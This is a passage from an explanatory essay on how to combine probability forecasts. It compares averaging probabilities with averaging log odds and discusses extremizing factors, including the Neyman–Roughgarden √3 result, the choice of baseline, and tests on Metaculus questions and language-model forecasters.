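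These percentages count how often a pool won, so a rule that wins more often could still have the worse average score. Many of the pairs also share models and questions. Because the comparison uses the Brier score, it provides little evidence about very small probabilities. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the geometric mean of odds is better for any set of forecasters.

Peng and colleagues also fitted weights to each pair of models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. For the best pairs in the 4,000-question groups, the weights on the two models' log odds add up to between 0.65 and 0.85, while in the geometric mean of odds they add up to 1. With the fitted weights, two forecasts of 90% would become a pooled forecast of 81% to 87%. This suggests that the models were overconfident, which could explain the mean's advantage, because the geometric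 mean of odds tends to give more extreme forecasts than the mean.

Fitting the weights helped more than switching between the two equal-weight pools. With fitted weights, the weighted sum of probabilities matched or beat the best model in 28.1% of pairs, compared with 7.5% for the weighted sum of log odds. Part of this gap may arise because the weighted sum of probabilities can also lower the forecasts. For the best pairs in the 4,000-question groups, its weights add up to between 0.66 and 0.79, so two forecasts of 50% become 33% to 40%, whereas the log-odds version always leaves them at 50%. If the models gave "yes" too much probability, only the weighted sum of probabilities could correct for it, as the unscaled geometric mean did on Metaculus.

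Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, pooled five runs of a single AI agent that searches the web before giving a probability. The runs can disagree because they make different searches. On 400 ForecastBench questions, averaging log odds scored slightly better than averaging probabilities, but Murphy reports that it did not do so consistently. The agent's submitted forecasts had to lie between 2% and 98%, so this test also leaves out more extreme probabilities.

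Murphy prefers averaging log odds on this benchmark anyway, partly because crashed runs, which the system records as 50% (zero in log odds), distort the result less. If four runs give 95% and one crashes, the mean of the probabilities falls to 86%, while the geometric mean of odds falls only to 91%. This helps someone running unreliable software, but dropping the crashed run would solve the problem with either pool.

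## Should the pooled forecast be made more extreme?

The weights that Peng and colleagues fitted to pairs of language models moved the pooled forecasts closer to 50%. Researchers who study human forecasters have mostly recommended the opposite correction, extremizing, which moves the pooled forecast further from 50%. In September 2021 Sevilla hesitated to recommend it because he had not read a theoretical justification that fully convinced him. By the end of December he had found one and tentatively made extremizing part of his default.

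An example from Alex Mennen shows why extremizing could help. Two experts start from 50%, and each reports 25% after seeing independent evidence. Each piece of evidence divides the odds by three, from 1:1 to 1:3, so someone who had seen both would reach 1:9, or 10%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 25%, because none of them can lie outside the range of the forecasts.

Extremizing multiplies the average log odds by a factor, d:

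pooled log odds = d × (average of the forecasters' log odds)

This is the same as raising the pooled odds to the power d. In the example, d = 2 gives the right answer, since 1:3 squared is 1:9. For n experts who start from 50% and have entirely independent evidence, the right value of d is n. If they have all seen the same evidence, the right value is 1, because the other experts add no information to the first.

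The forecasts alone don't show which of these situations applies. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads. Each puts the chance that it has two heads at 2/3. The pooled forecast should stay at 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but rise to 4/5 if they saw different flips.

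A simpler reason to extremize is that people hedge. A forecaster who knows that others have information she lacks may shade her answer towards 50%, and if everyone does this, the average moves towards 50% too. Members of a forecasting community can learn with practice not to hedge, but an average of calibrated forecasts can still be underconfident if each forecaster knows something different.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) built a pooling formula with one adjustable parameter in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, the geopolitical study on which Sevilla first relied. Sevilla reports that the extremized geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score of the methods they compared, and that the best-fitting factor lay between 1.161 and 3.921. That range is wide enough to turn a pooled forecast of 80% into anything from 83% to 99.6%. The researchers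 chose the factor using the known outcomes, which Sevilla later called cheating.

### The argument over Metaculus

When Simon M compared the simple pools on Metaculus questions, he also tried the geometric mean of odds with a factor of 2.5, near the middle of that range. With recency weighting, the Brier score improved only slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but the log score worsened from 0.370 to 0.386.

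Extremizing can improve the Brier score but worsen the log score, because the log score penalizes confident mistakes more. Extremizing by a factor of 2.5 turns a pooled forecast of 90% into 99.6%. This improves the average Brier score if such events happen more than about 95% of the time, but it improves the average log score only if they happen more than about 97% of the time. If the true frequency is 96%, the Brier score improves and the log score gets worse.

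Sevilla said the result lowered his confidence in extremizing. Eric Neyman then suggested a smaller factor. Sevilla tried 1.5 on recent questions, and the extremized pool performed best. He wrote that this had restored his faith in extremizing, and that it had been silly to recommend one fixed factor for everybody.

Simon M objected to this reasoning. Unless a set of forecasts is perfectly calibrated, some factor will always improve it in hindsight, but that doesn't show that the same factor will help with the next set. He also doubted that extremizing was needed here because, by Metaculus's own measure, the community had been 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident since. The forecasters had already removed most of the underconfidence that extremizing would correct.

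Sevilla shared some of these doubts, but he gave about a 70% chance that extremizing by whichever factor worked best on the last 100 resolved questions would beat the plain pool on the next 100. He argued that a community's confidence probably changes gradually, that he had tried only two factors and so had not searched hard for one that worked, and that a factor of 1.5 also worked on the last 330 questions. He admitted that much of his case was an appeal to the academic tradition of extremizing. Simon M was unimpressed by the tradition but found the point about gradual change the most persuasive, since the community had taken around five years to become less underconfident.

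Simon M then ran the test, repeatedly fitting the factor to the previous 100 questions and using it on later ones. Over about 200 questions, the extremized pool did marginally better, but he found it nearly indistinguishable from the plain geometric mean of odds and from the median. He offered to bet against Sevilla at 70% odds. His test is better evidence than the success of the 1.5 factor, because he fitted the factor to earlier questions than the ones he scored it on. However, a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed in 200 questions.

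He added that extremizing makes more sense when forecasters can't see one another's answers. If the forecasts are public, people have already absorbed some of what the others know. He thought the case for extremizing betting market prices was weaker still.

### Do log odds win only because they are more extreme?

Mennen attributed the empirical results in Sevilla's favour to underconfidence among the forecasters. When forecasters are underconfident, a more extreme pool scores better, and averaging log odds usually gives a more extreme forecast than averaging probabilities. (Mennen wrote "always", but forecasts of 88%, 88% and 1% have a mean of 59% and a geometric mean of odds of 45%, which is closer to 50%.) Mennen therefore expected the advantage to disappear if each pool were extremized by the factor that suited it best.

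Sevilla tried factors between 1 and 3 in steps of 0.05. The version he published in December used 899 Metaculus questions and recency weights. In it, the best factor was 1.55 for the mean of log odds and 1.60 for the mean of probabilities. With those factors, the Brier scores were 0.111 and 0.112, and the log scores were 0.350 and 0.355.

Before extremizing, the log scores on the same questions were 0.370 and 0.392. Extremizing shrank the gap from 0.022 to 0.005. More than three quarters of the advantage of averaging log odds therefore came from its being more extreme, so Mennen was mostly right about this data. The remaining 0.005 favours Sevilla, but he acknowledged that he had fitted both factors to the questions he was scoring, and a difference that small could be chance.

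He also replied that averaging log odds is not just a stronger version of averaging probabilities, because the mean of probabilities loses information from the extreme forecasts. His example of an insider and an outsider shows why no extremizing factor can restore it. If the insider says 0.1% and the outsider says 10%, extremizing the mean by a factor of 1.55 gives 1.05%, close to the 1.04% given by the geometric mean of odds. If the insider instead says 0.01%, the extremized mean is still 1.03%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.33%. Metaculus did not accept forecasts below 1% at the time, so Sevilla's test could not show whether this sensitivity is useful.

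### A factor chosen in advance

A way to choose the factor without looking at the outcomes changed Sevilla's mind. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022, first released in November 2021) treats pooling as a contest with an adversary. You choose a pooling method, and the adversary then decides what each expert knows and how it relates to the truth, so that your method does as badly as possible. The best method is the one that performs best under these worst-case conditions.

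No method can guarantee anything without some limit on the adversary. Suppose two experts each see a separate coin flip, and the question is whether the flips match. Both experts always say 50%, although together they know the answer. Toby Ord's card example has the same structure. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases with a condition they call projective substitutes, which requires diminishing returns from additional evidence. Roughly, if two groups of experts both learn what one more expert knows, each group should get no worse at predicting what the other believes.

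They measure a method by its share of the improvement that someone with all the experts' evidence would make over the prior, the estimate that everyone would give before seeing any evidence. If the condition holds, moving the average away from the prior by this factor guarantees more than leaving it alone:

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

| Forecasters (n) | Factor (d) | Guaranteed share, plain average | Guaranteed share, extremized |
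| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.29 | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 1.41 | 52% | 60% |
| 4 | 1.48 | 41% | 49% |
| 5 | 1.53 | 34% | 41% |
| 50 | 1.71 | 4% | 5% |

As n grows, d approaches √3, or about 1.73. It stays far below n because the person pooling the forecasts can't tell whether the adversary has given the experts independent evidence, which would justify a large factor, or the same evidence, which would justify none. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that no other method has a better guarantee for two experts. The guarantee is very weak for fifty, so the theorem offers little assurance about a typical Metaculus question, which has dozens of forecasters.

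The theorem applies to averages of estimates, such as forecasts of next year's economic growth, with accuracy measured by squared error. Sevilla applied the factor to log odds, arguing that the framework could reasonably be extended to them. Applying it directly to probabilities is legitimate but can give impossible values. If two experts both say 10% and the prior is 50%, multiplying the average's distance from the prior by 1.29 gives about −2%. Using log odds avoids that problem, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to them.

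When Neyman saw a draft of Sevilla's post, he wasn't sure that the share of possible improvement was the right thing to maximise, and preferred to measure how far the pooled odds were from the true ones. He was also unclear what a prior meant in this setting, and thought the extremizing factor should ultimately come from data. In the comments, he added that a fixed factor could probably be improved on. He suspected that forecasts need less extremizing when they are close together, because the experts probably know much the same things.

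In Sevilla's test on the 899 questions, applying the formula with recency weights still improved the log score of the mean of log odds from 0.370 to 0.351 and its Brier score from 0.116 to 0.111. These scores are almost exactly as good as those from the factor of 1.55 he had fitted in hindsight, so overfitting can't explain the gain. The test doesn't answer Simon M's other objection, though, because the scores average over all the questions, including those from the years when the community was badly underconfident.

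### More extreme than what?

Extremizing away from 50% assumes that the forecasters started there. If the two experts who report 25% started from 10% instead, the right answer is 50%, but extremizing away from 50% with d = 2 would move the pooled forecast the wrong way, to 10%.

Neyman and Roughgarden's method moves the average away from the prior, whatever that is. In log odds, with b for the log odds of the baseline, Sevilla's version is

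pooled log odds = b + d × (average log odds − b)

A baseline of 50% makes b zero and gives the earlier formula. Sevilla also tried a baseline of 36%, the share of his Metaculus questions that had resolved "yes". This gave a log score of 0.340 and a Brier score of 0.106, the best of any method he tested. Metaculus's own algorithm did worse, scoring 0.361 and 0.111 on the 774 questions for which it was available.

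Sevilla conceded that this was in a sense cheating, because nobody could have known that rate until the questions had resolved. To defend it, he resampled 995 resolved questions, and nine out of ten resamples gave rates between 33% and 38%. Resampling measures sampling error, not whether the rate was stable over time. His other check, which tracked the rate as questions resolved, is more relevant. The running rate was mostly between 28% and 37%, with a median of 31%, so a forecaster at the time would typically have used a somewhat lower baseline.

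The improvement from moving the baseline from 50% to 36% is surprising, because the move raises every pooled forecast, and the earlier tests suggested that Metaculus users already gave "yes" too much probability. One possible explanation is that extremizing from 50% makes forecasts for unlikely events too low. With dozens of forecasters, a pooled forecast of 20% becomes 8% with a baseline of 50%, but 12% with a baseline of 36%. Sevilla's scores don't show whether this explanation is correct.

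For rare events, the baseline can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Sevilla did not apply the formula to the four nuclear war forecasts, so the figures in this illustration are not his. The geometric mean of the forecasts' odds is 1:118, or 0.84%, and d for four forecasters is 1.48.

- A baseline of 50% gives 0.08%.
- A baseline of 1% gives 0.77%.
- A baseline of 0.1% gives 2.3%, which is higher than any of the four forecasts.

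The highest answer is nearly thirty times the lowest, whereas replacing the mean of probabilities with the geometric mean of odds changed the odds by a factor of only 1.3. The first figure is hard to defend because nobody starts from the view that a nuclear war this year is as likely as not. There is no agreed way to choose between the other two, though one lowers the estimate and the other nearly triples it.

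Sevilla recommended using a historical baseline more hesitantly than he recommended extremizing itself, and only where there is convincing evidence that the rate is fairly constant. One reader thought he had this backwards, because even an unreliable historical rate is probably closer than 50% to what forecasters started from. Sevilla agreed that the data supported this and said he hesitated mainly because he knew of no academic precedent. The same reader suggested taking the baseline from an earlier forecast on an identical question, or from well-calibrated people who know little about the subject. Either might work for nuclear war, although those people would have to be well calibrated on events that almost never happen.

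In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) study how to pool two experts' forecasts when the baseline is unknown and the experts' evidence is independent given the underlying situation. They look for the weight on each expert's log odds that minimizes the average squared distance from the ideal forecast in the worst case. The best weight is 0.585, which is equivalent to multiplying the average log odds by 1.17. The worst-case error is then 0.0255, compared with 0.0625 for the mean of probabilities, and no method can guarantee less than 0.0234.

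One of their examples shows why the factor is so much smaller than 2, even though the evidence is independent. Two experts start from 80%, or 4:1, and each moves to 8:1. Multiplying their odds gives 64:1, or 98.5%, but this counts the starting point twice. Each expert's evidence doubles the odds, so the right answer is 16:1, or 94.1%. A factor of 1.17 gives 91.9%, which is too low here but closer than the 88.9% from the geometric mean of odds. This supports extremizing only slightly from 50% when someone has two forecasts and no idea of the baseline, so two forecasts of 25% would become 22%.

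### Language models that hedge, and some that don't

The √3 has since been used in AI forecasting. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which several AI agents search the news and make separate forecasts, which a supervising agent reconciles. They found that language models give overly cautious forecasts, such as 60% when the evidence supports 85%, and attribute this to training on human feedback. They correct the forecasts with Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method that multiplies the log odds by one number and can also add another. They show that this is equivalent to a form of extremizing.

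Alur and colleagues used √3, taken from Neyman and Roughgarden, as a fixed multiplier, and it improved their forecasts. In hindsight, the best factor would have been 2.27 for the AI system and 1.72 for the superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) they compared it with. The second figure is very close to √3, but it is another factor fitted to known outcomes, and the gap between the two figures suggests that the right factor depends on who is forecasting.

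A later test from the same laboratory found the opposite. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, multiplied the log odds of a GPT-5.1 forecaster by √3 on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. The Brier score got 1.7% worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The forecasts for an event and for its opposite also became less consistent with each other. For example, if a model gives 60% to both, the total is 120%. Multiplying the log odds by √3 raises each forecast to 67% and the total to 134%.

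Moving all the probabilities slightly towards zero, by contrast, improved the Brier score by 1.2%. This suggests that the model, like Metaculus users, overestimated the probability of "yes". Extremizing from 50% corrects this poorly because it pushes every forecast above 50% higher. Averaging ten runs of the forecaster improved the score by 6.6%, more than either adjustment.

The theorem gives little reason to use √3 when pooling repeated runs of one model. The formula gives d = 1 for a single forecaster, and the runs have much more in common than the independent experts who would justify a large factor. Here the multiplier mainly corrects for hedging, and that correction was too strong for the forecaster Yuan and colleagues used. Someone with a few hundred resolved forecasts from the same system can estimate the factor from the older ones and check it on the newer ones, as Simon M did with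 Metaculus.
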